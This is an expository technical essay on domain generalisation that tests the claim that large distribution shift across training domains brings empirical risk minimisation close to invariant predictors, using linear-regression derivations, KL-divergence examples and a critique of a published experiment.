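# Does a large distribution shift across training domains let empirical risk minimisation match invariant predictors?

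## The question and the terms it uses

A supervised learning system uses labelled examples to fit a rule that predicts a label $y$ from an input $x$. The standard theory assumes that later inputs will come from the same distribution as the training examples, but often they do not. For example, a model that is accurate on scans from the hospital that supplied its training data may do badly at another hospital, where the scanners and patients differ. Domain generalisation is the branch of machine learning that uses data from several sources, such as different hospitals or cameras, and aims to find a rule that also works on sources absent from the training data.

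Each source is a *domain* (many papers write "environment"). *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) uses a set-up in which a domain is a dataset whose examples are drawn independently from one joint distribution of inputs and labels. The learner has examples from a handful of training domains and none from the test domain. It can generalise only if something carries over from the training domains to the test domain, and methods differ mainly in what they assume carries over. A change of scale alone does not make a new domain. Napoli and Borin (2026) note in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* that converting units doesn't change the process that generates the data, but moving a phone from the waist to the shin does.

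### Pooled training and spurious features

The simplest way to use several training domains is to put all their data together and choose the predictor with the lowest average error. This is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), or pooled training. For $E$ domains with $N$ examples each, Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, writes the quantity to minimise as

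$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{EN}\sum_{i=1}^{E}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(x_{ij}),\,y_{ij}\big),$$

where $f$ is the predictor and the loss $\ell$ scores its error on one example. With unlimited data this becomes the expected loss under the *pooled distribution*, the equal mixture of the training domains. The *domain label*, the record of which domain an example came from, plays no part. Anyone could shuffle the examples between domains and the sum would stay the same.

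The standard example of what can go wrong comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Suppose that most training pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert. A neural network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it will then fail on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach. The background is a *spurious feature*, meaning that it helps predict the label in training but its relation to the label changes from place to place. The animal's shape keeps the same relation to the label.

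An ordinary held-out test would not expose the shortcut. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, reduce the example to two features, the shape of the back and the colour of the background, and observe that adding the colour can raise accuracy on new pictures from the same source. The shortcut does harm on pictures from other sources, such as a farm that keeps both animals on the same ground.

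Comparing several domains gives a clue about which features are unreliable. In the version that Arjovsky and colleagues give, 80% of the cows in the first country stand on grass and 90% of those in the second. The association is strong in both countries, but the change between them marks the background as unreliable. Pooling the data hides this change. With equal numbers of cows from each country, 85% of the pooled cows stand on grass, exactly as in a single country with a steady 85%.

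### The invariant predictor

The alternative to the shortcut is a predictor built on features whose relation to the label is the same in every domain. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, give the definition for linear models. There must be a fixed set of features $S^*$ and a fixed vector of coefficients $\gamma^*$, with non-zero entries only for the features in $S^*$, such that in every domain $e$

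$$Y^e=\mu+X^e\gamma^*+\varepsilon^e,\qquad \varepsilon^e\sim F_\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon^e \text{ independent of } X^e_{S^*}.$$

The intercept $\mu$ and the noise distribution $F_\varepsilon$ are also the same in every domain, but the distribution of the inputs may change in any way. Arjovsky and colleagues, like Fan and colleagues, use a looser condition in which only the average of $Y$ given the chosen features has to stay the same, so the labels may be noisier in one domain than in another.

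ERM can differ greatly from such a predictor, as an example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows. A feature $x_1$ has variance $s$. The target $y$ equals $x_1$ plus noise of variance $s$, and a second feature $x_2$ equals $y$ plus noise of variance 1. In one training domain $s$ is 10, and in the other it is 20. The rule $\hat y = x_1$ is invariant in the looser sense. Least squares on both features puts a weight of 10/11 on $x_2$ in the first domain and 20/21 in the second. Pooling the two domains in equal parts gives the same weights as $s=15$, which are 1/16 on $x_1$ and 15/16 on $x_2$.

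This pooled rule predicts much better on the training domains, with a mean squared error of about 0.92 in the first and 0.96 in the second, against 10 and 20 for the invariant rule. But in a test domain where someone has fixed $x_2$ at a million, the pooled rule is off by more than 900,000, while the invariant rule does as well as it did in training. More generally, Fan and colleagues show that the invariant coefficients need not be the best linear predictor in any one domain, but that they minimise the worst error over all domains that keep the average of $Y$ given the important features unchanged, subject to a cap on the variances.

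Invariance is closely related to causation but distinct from it. Peters and colleagues prove that the direct causes of $Y$ satisfy their definition of invariance in a linear structural equation model, where each variable is a linear function of its direct causes plus noise. They assume that whatever makes the domains differ does not act on $Y$ itself. Omitting a direct cause, or replacing it with an indirect one, can break the invariance.

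A predictor can also be invariant without being causal. In the extreme case, where all domains are identical and the variables are jointly Gaussian, every subset of the features yields an invariant predictor, including subsets that contain spurious features. Similarly, if the pattern of animals and backgrounds were the same in every country, background colour would pass the invariance test. With more domains, and stronger interventions producing them, fewer subsets remain invariant. Peters and colleagues prove that in a linear Gaussian model, the features shared by all the invariant subsets are exactly the direct causes of $Y$ if, for instance, each variable other than $Y$ has its own domain in which an intervention sets it to a value other than its usual mean. However, when an unobserved factor influences both $Y$ and its causes, regressing $Y$ on those causes no longer returns the causal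 coefficients.

### What invariant risk minimisation requires

Testing every subset of features is out of the question when the features are pixels. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues propose, instead learns a representation $\Phi$ of the input together with a classifier $w$ on top of it. The constraint is that the same $w$ must be the best possible classifier on $\Phi$ in every training domain at once:

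$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training domain } e,$$

where $R^e$ is the expected loss in domain $e$. A representation that keeps the background colour violates the constraint in the cow example, since the best classifier puts more weight on green where 90% of cows stand on grass than where 80% do. Dropping the colour removes the conflict. Because the constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own, practitioners use a relaxed version. It fixes $w$ at 1 and adds a penalty, $\lambda$ times the squared gradient of each domain's loss with respect to $w$. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives back ERM.

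IRM needs domain labels. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, states that the method works only if the spurious correlations vary across the training domains while the relation that matters stays the same. IRM is therefore designed to benefit from differences between training domains, but it is not obvious that ERM, which never uses the domain labels, would benefit from them too.

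### The puzzle and Zheng and Teng's answer

In theory, ERM should perform worse than methods designed for unseen domains. But when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared it with eight such methods on a common testbed, DomainBed, giving each the same networks and tuning effort, none beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one percentage point. Later studies have found similar results. Napoli and Borin found no alternative training objective that did significantly better than ERM overall at recognising activities from phone sensors. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, report only marginal gains over ERM for methods that combine video, sound and other signals, although several of those methods did clearly better on one task, diagnosing faults in motors. Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, write that the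 reason for ERM's successes "is not well understood".

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that their ERM baseline was strong because they used a larger network, heavy data augmentation, careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. They also asked whether ERM's performance on unseen domains was the best achievable or "simply as bad as every other alternative". A tie between ERM and IRM on a benchmark is therefore not evidence that ERM has found an invariant predictor, since IRM may not have found one either.

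Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, look for a deeper cause in the data. They argue that a large distribution shift across the training domains improves learning even under ERM. The larger the shift, they argue, the closer the learned model comes to an invariant predictor, which gives stable predictions on both known and unseen domains. They call this claim counterintuitive. On this account, the datasets on which ERM does well either satisfy a causal condition on how the labels arise or have widely separated training domains. As support, they offer a proposition about linear data, two theorems that give upper bounds on prediction error, and experiments on synthetic data.

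In this thesis, "shift" means the *spread*, or how much the training domains differ from one another. It doesn't mean the distance between the training domains and the test domain, which nobody claims is helpful. Zheng's later paper bounds test error with a term that sums the distances between every training domain and every test domain, so the guarantee weakens as they move apart. This is compatible with the thesis. Photographs from six very different countries may prepare a classifier for a seventh better than photographs from six similar ones, but photographs from a seventh country unlike any of them will still be hard to classify.

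To measure spread, Zheng and Teng use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ with densities $p$ and $q$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P;Q)=\int p\,\log\frac{p}{q}\,d\mu .$$

The divergence is the average, over examples drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each example is under $P$ than under $Q$. It is zero when the distributions are identical and infinite when events that are possible under $P$ are impossible under $Q$. For example, if the distributions describe only whether a cow stands on grass, a country with 80% of its cows on grass has a divergence of about 0.04 from one with 90%, and about 1.36 from one with 10%. Its divergence from a country where every cow stands on grass is infinite, because 20% of its cows are off grass, which is impossible in the other country. The order also matters, since the 100% country has a finite divergence from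 the 80% one.

Zheng and Teng apply the measure to the joint distribution of inputs and labels, so it reflects every kind of difference between domains, and a large value need not mean that the spurious relation has changed. For example, if one country's photographer worked at noon and another's at dusk, the two domains may be very far apart in KL divergence even though cows stand on grass equally often in both.

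### Three meanings of "match"

The claim that ERM matches an invariant predictor can mean three things, and Zheng and Teng's paper contains all of them.

In the strictest sense of "match", empirical risk minimisation and the invariant predictor have the **same coefficients**, meaning that pooled least squares converges to $\gamma^*$. Zheng and Teng's proposition about linear data is of this kind. Such a result is very useful because Fan and colleagues show that the distance between a coefficient vector and the invariant one can serve as a proxy for its possible extra error in the worst unseen domain.

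A weaker claim is that the two make the **same decisions**. Zheng and Teng's theorems measure the average absolute difference between the outputs of two predictors, which for yes-or-no classifiers is the share of inputs on which they disagree. Two classifiers can make the same decisions with different coefficients. For example, if a classifier outputs "cow" whenever a weighted score is positive, doubling every weight changes none of its outputs. The average also depends on which inputs it is taken over. A classifier that relies on the background and one that relies on shape may agree on nearly every picture from the training countries but disagree on pictures taken on a beach.

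**Similar accuracy on unseen domains** is the weakest kind of match. Benchmarks measure it, and Zheng and Teng report it for their experiments on coloured digits. Two yes-or-no classifiers that are each right 75% of the time can disagree on half of all inputs if they make mistakes on different ones. Accuracy may also be high because the test was easy. The background shortcut, for example, scores well in any new country where cows graze on grass. An invariant predictor doesn't have to be equally accurate everywhere. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) notes that the loss of even a truly invariant predictor can differ between domains, as it does for the rule $\hat y=x_1$ above, whose squared error is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other.

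## What pooled training can see of the differences between domains

ERM minimises the expected loss under the pooled distribution, so the training domains affect its solution only through their mixture. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (Diaz, Golland and colleagues, 2026) defines ERM this way because medical scans often lack reliable records of where they came from.

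Two sets of domains with the same mixture therefore give the same ERM solution, even if the domains are much further apart in one set than in the other. A larger shift between domains can help ERM only by changing the mixture.

### Different domains, same mixture

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two binary features and a binary label. The feature $X_1$ agrees with the label 75% of the time in both of two domains. The feature $X_2$ agrees with it 80% of the time in one domain and 90% in the other, so $X_1$ is invariant and $X_2$ is spurious. When the two domains are pooled in equal parts, $X_2$ agrees with the label 85% of the time.

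Replacing the rates of 80% and 90% with 70% and 100% leaves the pooled distribution unchanged, although the KL divergence from the 70% domain to the 100% domain is infinite. Setting both rates to 85% also leaves it unchanged, and the divergence is then zero. ERM therefore returns the same predictor in all three cases. Similarly, in the coloured-digit tests, ERM depends only on the average of the colour flip rates.

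Lin and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion by constructing another pair of domains, where $X_2$ agrees with the label 85% of the time in both domains, while $X_1$ agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. The mixture is again identical, but now $X_2$ is the invariant feature, so no method that works from the mixture alone can pick the invariant feature in both cases. They prove that for any pooled distribution of the kind they study, some other process generates the same distribution with different invariant features.

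They also built both versions as sets of digit images, with shape as $X_1$ and colour as $X_2$. ERM reached almost the same training accuracy on each, 86.4% and 86.3%. On a test domain where the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was 14.5% when colour was spurious and 80.1% when shape was. IRM, which had the domain labels, scored 66.4% and 84.7%. These results fit a model that relied mainly on colour both times, since colour was the better predictor in the pool. ERM did well in the second case because the data were set up with shape as the spurious feature, and the pooled data could not have distinguished that case from the first.

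For spread to explain ERM's success, then, it has to make the spurious feature a worse predictor in the mixture.

### An exception when batches come from one domain

The mixture argument depends on the training examples being in random order, which is normal practice. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, whose makers shuffled the original data so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. This made the two sets more alike but discarded information about what is stable from one writer to the next.

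Keeping the domains apart during training can change the result even when the loss has no invariance penalty. Xu, Gu and Fang (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance*, study a model that has to recover a matrix from linear measurements. This matrix is the sum of an invariant matrix and a spurious one that changes between domains. They train the model with stochastic gradient descent, which updates it after each small batch of examples. If every batch mixes the domains, the model converges to the invariant matrix plus the average spurious one. If each batch comes from a single domain and the steps are large, it can converge to the invariant matrix alone.

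A simplified calculation shows why. Early in training, each step multiplies the spurious part of the model by about $1+\eta\sigma$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\sigma$ is the strength of the spurious signal in that batch. Suppose $\sigma$ alternates between 3 and −1. With $\eta=0.8$ the factors are 3.4 and 0.2, so two steps multiply the spurious part by 0.68 and it shrinks. With $\eta=0.1$ the factors are 1.3 and 0.9, so two steps multiply the spurious part by 1.17 and it grows. In mixed batches $\sigma$ is always about 1, so the spurious part grows at either step size.

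Xu and colleagues therefore require the spurious signal to vary widely between domains relative to its average. They show that this variation helps under an ordinary squared loss. But forming the batches requires sorting the data by domain, so the method uses domain labels and is not pooled training in the sense of ERM.

### Zheng and Teng's linear example

Zheng and Teng begin their argument with a small linear model:

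$$y=\gamma z_1+\varepsilon_1,\qquad z_2=y+\varepsilon_2 .$$

Here $z_1$ is a cause of $y$, and $z_2$ is a noisy copy of $y$. The variables $z_1$, $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent, with mean zero and variances $a$, $b$ and $c$. The invariant predictor puts weight $\gamma$ on $z_1$ and no weight on $z_2$.

For one domain, least squares puts a weight of $\gamma c/(b+c)$ on $z_1$ and $b/(b+c)$ on $z_2$. $z_1$ leaves $\varepsilon_1$ unexplained in $y$ and $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ unexplained in $z_2$. The weight on $z_2$ is the share of the variance of $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ that comes from $\varepsilon_1$. These weights are a special case of a formula that Fan and colleagues give for any number of features.

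With several domains of equal size, pooled least squares depends on the averages of the variances, $\bar a$, $\bar b$ and $\bar c$. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ solve

$$\begin{pmatrix}\bar a & \gamma\bar a\\ \gamma\bar a & \gamma^2\bar a+\bar b+\bar c\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_1\\ w_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\gamma\bar a\\ \gamma^2\bar a+\bar b\end{pmatrix}.$$

Subtracting $\gamma$ times the top row from the bottom row leaves $(\bar b+\bar c)\,w_2=\bar b$. The solution is therefore

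$$w_2=\frac{\bar b}{\bar b+\bar c},\qquad w_1=\gamma\,\frac{\bar c}{\bar b+\bar c}.$$

Zheng and Teng get a different result because they compute the ratio $b_e/(b_e+c_e)$ in each domain and then average the ratios. With $b=1$ and two domains where $c$ is 0.1 and 3.9, the ratios are 0.91 and 0.20, and their average is 0.56. The correct pooled weight is $1/(1+2)=0.33$, which is also the weight when $c$ is 2 in both domains, so the spread in the noise makes no difference once its average is fixed.

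The averaged formula does not support their thesis either. It gives 0.56 for the two different domains and 0.33 for the two identical ones, which would make spread harmful. The same holds whenever $b$ is constant, because $b/(b+c)$ is a convex function of $c$, and the average of a convex function is never below its value at the average.

Averaging the coefficients is correct when the features have the same distribution in every domain. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015) study that case in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*. In one of their examples, $y$ depends on two independent features. The first feature's coefficient is always 1, and the second's varies evenly between −4 and 6. The spread again makes no difference, because pooled regression gives both features a weight of 1, as it would if the second coefficient were always 1. In Zheng and Teng's example, however, $z_2$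 varies more in the noisier domains, so those domains have more influence on the fit, with each domain's coefficient weighted in proportion to $b_e+c_e$.

The next step in Zheng and Teng's argument also fails. They observe that the learned weights approach the invariant ones if the sum of the $c_e$ is much larger than the sum of the $b_e$. Since their definition of invariance requires the label noise $b$ to stay constant, they conclude that $c_e$ must grow from domain to domain and that the domains must therefore be far apart in KL divergence. But setting $c=100$ in every domain also satisfies the condition, and the divergence between domains is then zero.

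In fact, the divergence and the pooled weight depend on different things. If two domains differ only in $c$, the KL divergence from domain 1 to domain 2 is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_1;P_2)=\tfrac12\,(r-1-\ln r),\qquad r=\frac{c_1}{c_2},$$

which depends only on the ratio of the two variances. The pooled weight depends only on their average. The pairs (0.001, 0.039), (0.1, 3.9) and (100, 3900) all have the same ratio, and so the same divergences, about 1.3 in one direction and 17.2 in the other. With $b=1$, their pooled weights on $z_2$ are 0.98, 0.33 and 0.0005. A very noisy domain does bring ERM closer to the invariant predictor, but only because $z_2$ is then a poor predictor on average. Its instability plays no part.

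### Shifts in the mean or slope of the spurious feature

Domains can differ in more than noise. In *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026) model a spurious feature as an offset, plus a slope times $y$, plus noise, where the offset, slope and noise variance may all change between domains. They also let the spurious feature depend on the invariant features. Differences in offset or slope do affect pooled training, because mixing domains with different averages adds variance that no single domain has.

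Take offsets first, with $z_2=m_e+y+\varepsilon_2$ and a regression that includes an intercept. In the pool, the offset acts as additional noise in $z_2$, with variance $\mathrm{Var}(m)$ across domains. The weight on $z_2$ becomes

$$w_2=\frac{b}{b+c+\mathrm{Var}(m)} .$$

If $b=c=1$, the weight is 1/2 when two domains have the same offset and 1/11 when their offsets are −3 and 3. In this case Zheng and Teng's thesis is right, and even their measure of spread works. For two equal domains with KL divergence $K$ between them, the weight is $b/(b+c+cK/2)$, which falls steadily as $K$ rises. Their averaged formula would not show this benefit, because the coefficient within each domain is 1/2 whatever the offsets are.

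Now let the slope vary, with $z_2=s_e\,y+\varepsilon_2$. The variance of $y$ is $\gamma^2a+b$ in every domain, and the pooled equations give

$$w_2=\frac{\bar s\,b}{\mathrm{Var}(s)\,(\gamma^2a+b)+\bar s^{2}b+c}.$$

With all the constants equal to 1 and an average slope of 1, the weight is 1/2 when the slopes are equal and 1/10 when they are −1 and 3. With slopes of −1 and 3, a high $y$ goes with a high $z_2$ in one domain and a low $z_2$ in the other, so $z_2$ is much less informative about $y$ in the pooled data.

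The spread needed can be very small if the slopes cancel. Slopes of −0.1 and 0.1 average to zero, so pooled least squares gives $z_2$ no weight. Moving one domain away from another does not always help, because it changes the average slope as well as the variance. If one slope stays at 0, the weight on $z_2$ is 0.10 when the other slope is 0.2, rises to 0.29 when it is 1, and falls back to 0.15 when it is 4.

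### Shifts in the label or in the causal feature

Spread can also push ERM towards the spurious feature. Suppose that the mean of $\varepsilon_1$ differs between domains, so that $y=\mu_e+\gamma z_1+\varepsilon_1$ while $z_2$ is still $y+\varepsilon_2$. The shift adds to the variance of $y$ that $z_1$ can't explain, and $z_2$ carries the same shift. The weight on $z_2$ rises to

$$w_2=\frac{b+\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{b+\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+c},$$

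which is 10/11 when $b=c=1$ and the means are −3 and 3. A defender of the thesis could fairly reply that this case breaks the invariance assumption, because the average of $y$ for a given $z_1$ is no longer the same in every domain.

That reply doesn't cover differences in the variance of $\varepsilon_1$, which the looser definition of invariance allows. If $c=1$ and $b$ is 1 in both domains, the weight on $z_2$ is 1/2. If $b$ is 1 in one domain and 39 in the other, the weight is 20/21. The domains are now further apart and the rule $\hat y=\gamma z_1$ is still invariant, but ERM is further from that rule. As with $c$, the weight changes because the average of $b$ changes, not because its values are more spread out.

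Finally, a shift in the mean or variance of $z_1$ can make the KL divergence arbitrarily large without changing the weights. The table compares these cases for two domains of equal size, with $\gamma$ and all the variances equal to 1 except where a row lists a different value. When the divergence differs between the two directions, the table gives the larger value.

| What differs | Pooled weight on $z_2$ | Values in the two domains | Resulting weight | KL divergence |
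|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $b/(b+c)$ | none | 1/2 | 0 |
| Mean of $z_1$ | $b/(b+c)$ | −3 and 3 | 1/2 | 18 |
| Variance of $\varepsilon_2$ | $b/(b+\bar c)$ | 0.05 and 1.95 | 1/2 | 17 |
| Offset of $z_2$ | $b/(b+c+\mathrm{Var}(m))$ | −3 and 3 | 1/11 | 18 |
| Slope of $z_2$ on $y$ | $\bar s b/(\mathrm{Var}(s)(\gamma^2a+b)+\bar s^2b+c)$ | −1 and 3 | 1/10 | 16 |
| Mean of $\varepsilon_1$ | $(b+\mathrm{Var}(\mu))/(b+\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+c)$ | −3 and 3 | 10/11 | 18 |

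Every row except "Nothing" has a divergence between 16 and 18, yet the weight on the spurious feature ranges from 1/11 to 10/11. A single number for the distance between joint distributions can't predict how close ERM will come to the invariant predictor, because it also matters which part of the distribution shifts.

The row for the variance of $\varepsilon_2$ shows how much information pooling can lose. Zhang and colleagues prove that the invariant features are identifiable under several conditions, one of which concerns the ratio of a spurious feature's squared slope to its noise variance. If this ratio differs between domains, a method that keeps the domains separate can identify the feature as spurious. In that row the ratio is 20 in one domain and about 0.5 in the other, but pooled least squares gives the same answer as it would for two identical domains. Zhang and colleagues likewise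 conclude that Bayesian inference on pooled data can be systematically biased towards including spurious predictors.

### Why a flexible model may lose the benefit

These weights are for linear regression. A more flexible model, such as a neural network, may not benefit from a large offset in the same way, because it can infer which domain an example came from. With offsets of −3 and 3, the sign of $z_2-\gamma z_1$ identifies the domain about 98% of the time. The best predictor on the pooled data in effect uses this to subtract the likely offset, then puts a weight of about 1/2 on the rest of $z_2$, as it would within a single domain.

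Suppose the test domain has an offset of 6. The linear rule, with its weight of 1/11, overestimates $y$ by about 0.5 on average. The flexible rule predicts as if the examples came from the domain with offset 3, and overestimates $y$ by about 1.5. Moving the training domains further apart makes them easier to distinguish, so the flexible rule comes closer to using a separate shortcut for each. For such a model, more spread of this kind does not lead to the invariant predictor, even with unlimited data.

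### The regression test with 3 and 30 domains

Zheng and Teng test their claim on synthetic data from a 20-dimensional version of their example. The dataset D1 has three training domains ($e=1$ to 3) and D2 has thirty ($e=1$ to 30), where $e$ sets the amount of noise. Each domain has 10,000 samples. They train a linear model by ERM on each dataset and plot its weights next to the true ones. The weights from D2 are closer to the true ones, and they take this as support for the idea that more spread and more domains help.

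The pooled formula predicts the same result without using the spread. Suppose the label noise has variance 1 in every domain. If $e$ is the variance of $\varepsilon_2$, then $\bar c$ is 2 in D1 and 15.5 in D2, and the predicted weights on the spurious features are 0.33 and 0.06. If $e$ is the standard deviation, $\bar c$ is about 4.7 in D1 and 315 in D2, and the weights are 0.18 and 0.003.

The printed code multiplies standard normal noise by $e$, so $e$ is a standard deviation. It also multiplies the label noise by $e$, although Zheng and Teng hold that this noise must stay the same in all domains. With both kinds of noise scaled, $\bar b$ equals $\bar c$ and the weight on the spurious features is 1/2 however many domains there are.

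The code closely resembles a listing in the IRM paper, where Arjovsky and colleagues scale the label noise and leave the noise in the spurious feature at 1. The choice of which noise to scale decides what the experiment appears to show:

| Noise that grows with $e$ | Predicted weight, $e=1$ to 3 | Predicted weight, $e=1$ to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious feature only (Zheng and Teng's text) | 0.18 | 0.003 |
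| Both (Zheng and Teng's printed code) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Label only (Arjovsky and colleagues' code) | 0.82 | 0.997 |

In all three versions, the domains move further apart as $e$ grows. ERM gets closer to the invariant predictor in only one of them, and in another it comes to rely almost entirely on the spurious feature.

The published results suggest that the experiment followed the text and not the printed code. Zheng and Teng report that on D1 the spurious weights of the methods other than IRM and its variants stay around 0.2. They also report ERM's mean squared error as 14.7, 16.3, 19.4 and 23.3 for $e=1$ to 4, where $e=4$ is outside the training range. With label noise of variance 1 and a spurious weight $w$ of 0.18 in each of the 20 dimensions, the expected error is

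$$20\,\big[(1-w)^2+w^2e^2\big],$$

which gives 14.2, 16.1, 19.2 and 23.5. The printed code would instead give errors of 10, 40, 90 and 160. The invariant predictor would have an error of 20 in every domain, so ERM does better than it on the three training domains and worse on the new one.

Zheng and Teng trained each method at least ten times and showed only the run with the lowest error outside the training domains. This makes every method look better, but it should matter little for ERM here, since least squares has a single solution and the samples are large.

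The more serious problem is that D2 differs from D1 in three ways: it has more domains, they are further apart, and the spurious features are much noisier on average. Under the formula, the noise accounts for the whole improvement. A single domain with $e$ of about 17.8 would have the same average noise variance as D2 and give the same weight of 0.003, with no shift between training domains. Conversely, thirty widely separated domains with the same average noise variance as D1 would leave the weight at 0.18.

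## When pooled training recovers the invariant predictor

One formula covers all the two-feature regressions above. Suppose that in every domain $y^e=(\gamma^*)^\top x^e+\varepsilon^e$, where $\varepsilon^e$ is the part of the label that the invariant predictor leaves unexplained. Let the inputs have mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma_e=\mathbb E[x^e(x^e)^\top]$. Pooled least squares on domains of equal size solves

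$$\Big(\sum_e\Sigma_e\Big)\,w=\sum_e\mathbb E[x^e y^e].$$

Substituting for $y^e$ gives the *pooled bias*, the gap between the pooled coefficients and the invariant ones:

$$w-\gamma^*=\Big(\sum_e\Sigma_e\Big)^{-1}\sum_e\mathbb E[x^e\varepsilon^e].$$

If the domains differ in size, each term in the two sums gets a weight in proportion to its domain's size.

In Zheng and Teng's example, the cause $z_1$ is uncorrelated with the label noise, but $z_2$ contains that noise. Therefore $\mathbb E[x\varepsilon]=(0,b)$ in each domain, and the formula gives the pooled weights found earlier. The coefficient on $z_1$ is also wrong, because $z_2$ accounts for part of $z_1$'s contribution to the prediction.

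Fan and colleagues call a feature $x_j$ a *pooled linear spurious variable* if $\sum_e\mathbb E[x_j^e\varepsilon^e]\neq 0$, where $\varepsilon^e$ is the noise in domain $e$. Their Proposition 4.1 bounds the pooled bias above and below by multiples of the length of the vector $\frac1E\sum_e\mathbb E[x^e\varepsilon^e]$, where $E$ is the number of domains and the multiples depend on the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the covariance matrices. The bias is therefore zero only if there are no such variables, meaning that each feature's correlations with the noise are absent or cancel across domains.

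A larger sample does not remove the bias, because the fitted coefficients approach the pooled optimum, which is biased. With $E$ domains, $n$ examples per domain and $p$ features, they come within roughly $\sqrt{p/(nE)}$ of it. Fan and colleagues add that penalised least squares has the same problem.

They also separate the mean of the domains' biases from the variance. ERM's error depends on the mean. The variance measures how much the spurious relation changes between domains, which a method with domain labels can exploit. Zheng and Teng's thesis holds only if a large variance brings about a small mean, and the formula doesn't guarantee that.

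### Features unrelated to the noise

In the simplest case, there is no pooled bias because every feature is uncorrelated with $\varepsilon^e$ in every domain. Pooled least squares then returns $\gamma^*$ however the inputs are distributed, provided that no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. This holds even with a single domain, and does not depend on the spread across domains.

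The best predictor on the pooled data may ignore features that are correlated with the label. Suppose someone labels animals by looking only at their shape. Most pictures of cows show grass, so the background is correlated with the label, but it adds no information once the shape is known. The best predictor on the pooled data therefore gives the background no weight.

The model must also be able to express the true relation. Suppose $y=x^2$ plus noise in every domain and the learner fits a straight line with an intercept. If $x$ is distributed symmetrically around $m$, the best slope is $2m$. Two equal domains centred on 1 and 3, with the same variance, therefore have best slopes of 2 and 6, so no straight line is best in both, even though the relation between $x$ and $y$ is the same. Pooling the domains gives a slope of 4.

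### Biases that cancel

Biases in individual domains can also cancel when the slopes $s_e$ in $z_2=s_e\,y+\varepsilon_2$ average to zero. The correlation between $z_2$ and the label noise is $s_e b$, so slopes of −1 and 1 cancel. Slopes of 1 and 3 are just as far apart, but with them pooled training puts a weight of 0.29 on $z_2$ when the other constants are 1.

Whether the biases from different domains cancel depends on the proportions in which the domains are mixed. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, prove that if any feature is correlated with the noise in at least one domain, ERM is biased for almost every choice of proportions, so proportions chosen at random would leave some bias with probability one.

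This result concerns only a bias of exactly zero, and the bias can be small without perfect balance. With slopes of 1 and −1 and a 60:40 split, the weight on $z_2$ is only 0.07. Data collectors can also balance the split on purpose, for example by photographing as many cows on sand as on grass.

Having several spurious features is a more serious obstacle. Suppose the correlations of two features with the noise are 1 and 2 in one domain, and −1 and −1 in another. Mixing the domains equally cancels only the first feature's correlation, and mixing them 1:2 cancels only the second's, so no mixture of these two domains removes both.

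Cancellation works better for flexible models in some problems than in others. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a classification model in which the label $y$ is 1 or −1 and a spurious feature is normally distributed around $y\mu_e$ with variance $\sigma_e^2$. In a single domain, the best classifier gives this feature a weight of $2\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$ in the log-odds of the label. If two equally sized domains with the same variance are pooled, and $\mu_e$ is $\mu$ in one and $-\mu$ in the other, the feature has the same distribution for both labels, so even an unrestricted classifier gains nothing from it.

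In the regression example, by contrast, a flexible model can still use $z_2$ after the slopes cancel. A large $z_2$, positive or negative, suggests that $y$ is far from zero, and $z_1$ suggests the sign of $y$. Linear regression can't combine the two variables in this way.

### Spurious features with a lot of noise

The pooled bias also shrinks if the spurious feature becomes very noisy, as in the earlier weight $b/(b+\bar c)$, because the covariance matrix in the formula grows. The correlation $\mathbb E[z_2\varepsilon_1]$ stays at $b$, so $z_2$ is still a pooled linear spurious variable.

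Whether pooled training recovers the invariant predictor depends on how much of the feature's variance is noise, so a large variance alone is not enough. For example, recording a length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by a million, but it also divides its coefficient by a thousand, so the predictions stay the same.

A small weight on $z_2$ is also less safe than a weight of zero, because even a weight of 0.01 causes a large error if $z_2$ takes extreme values in the test domain.

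### Many domains with random correlations

With many domains, biases might cancel by chance. If each domain's slope $s_e$ is drawn independently from a distribution with mean $s_0$ and variance $\tau^2$, the average slope over $E$ domains has mean $s_0$ and standard deviation $\tau/\sqrt E$.

If $s_0=0$ and $E$ is large, the typical size (root mean square) of the weight on $z_2$ is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt E}\cdot\frac{\tau b}{\tau^2(\gamma^2a+b)+c}.$$

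With all the constants equal to 1, this is $1/(3\sqrt E)$, or about 0.11 for 10 domains and 0.03 for 100. Halving the bias takes four times as many domains.

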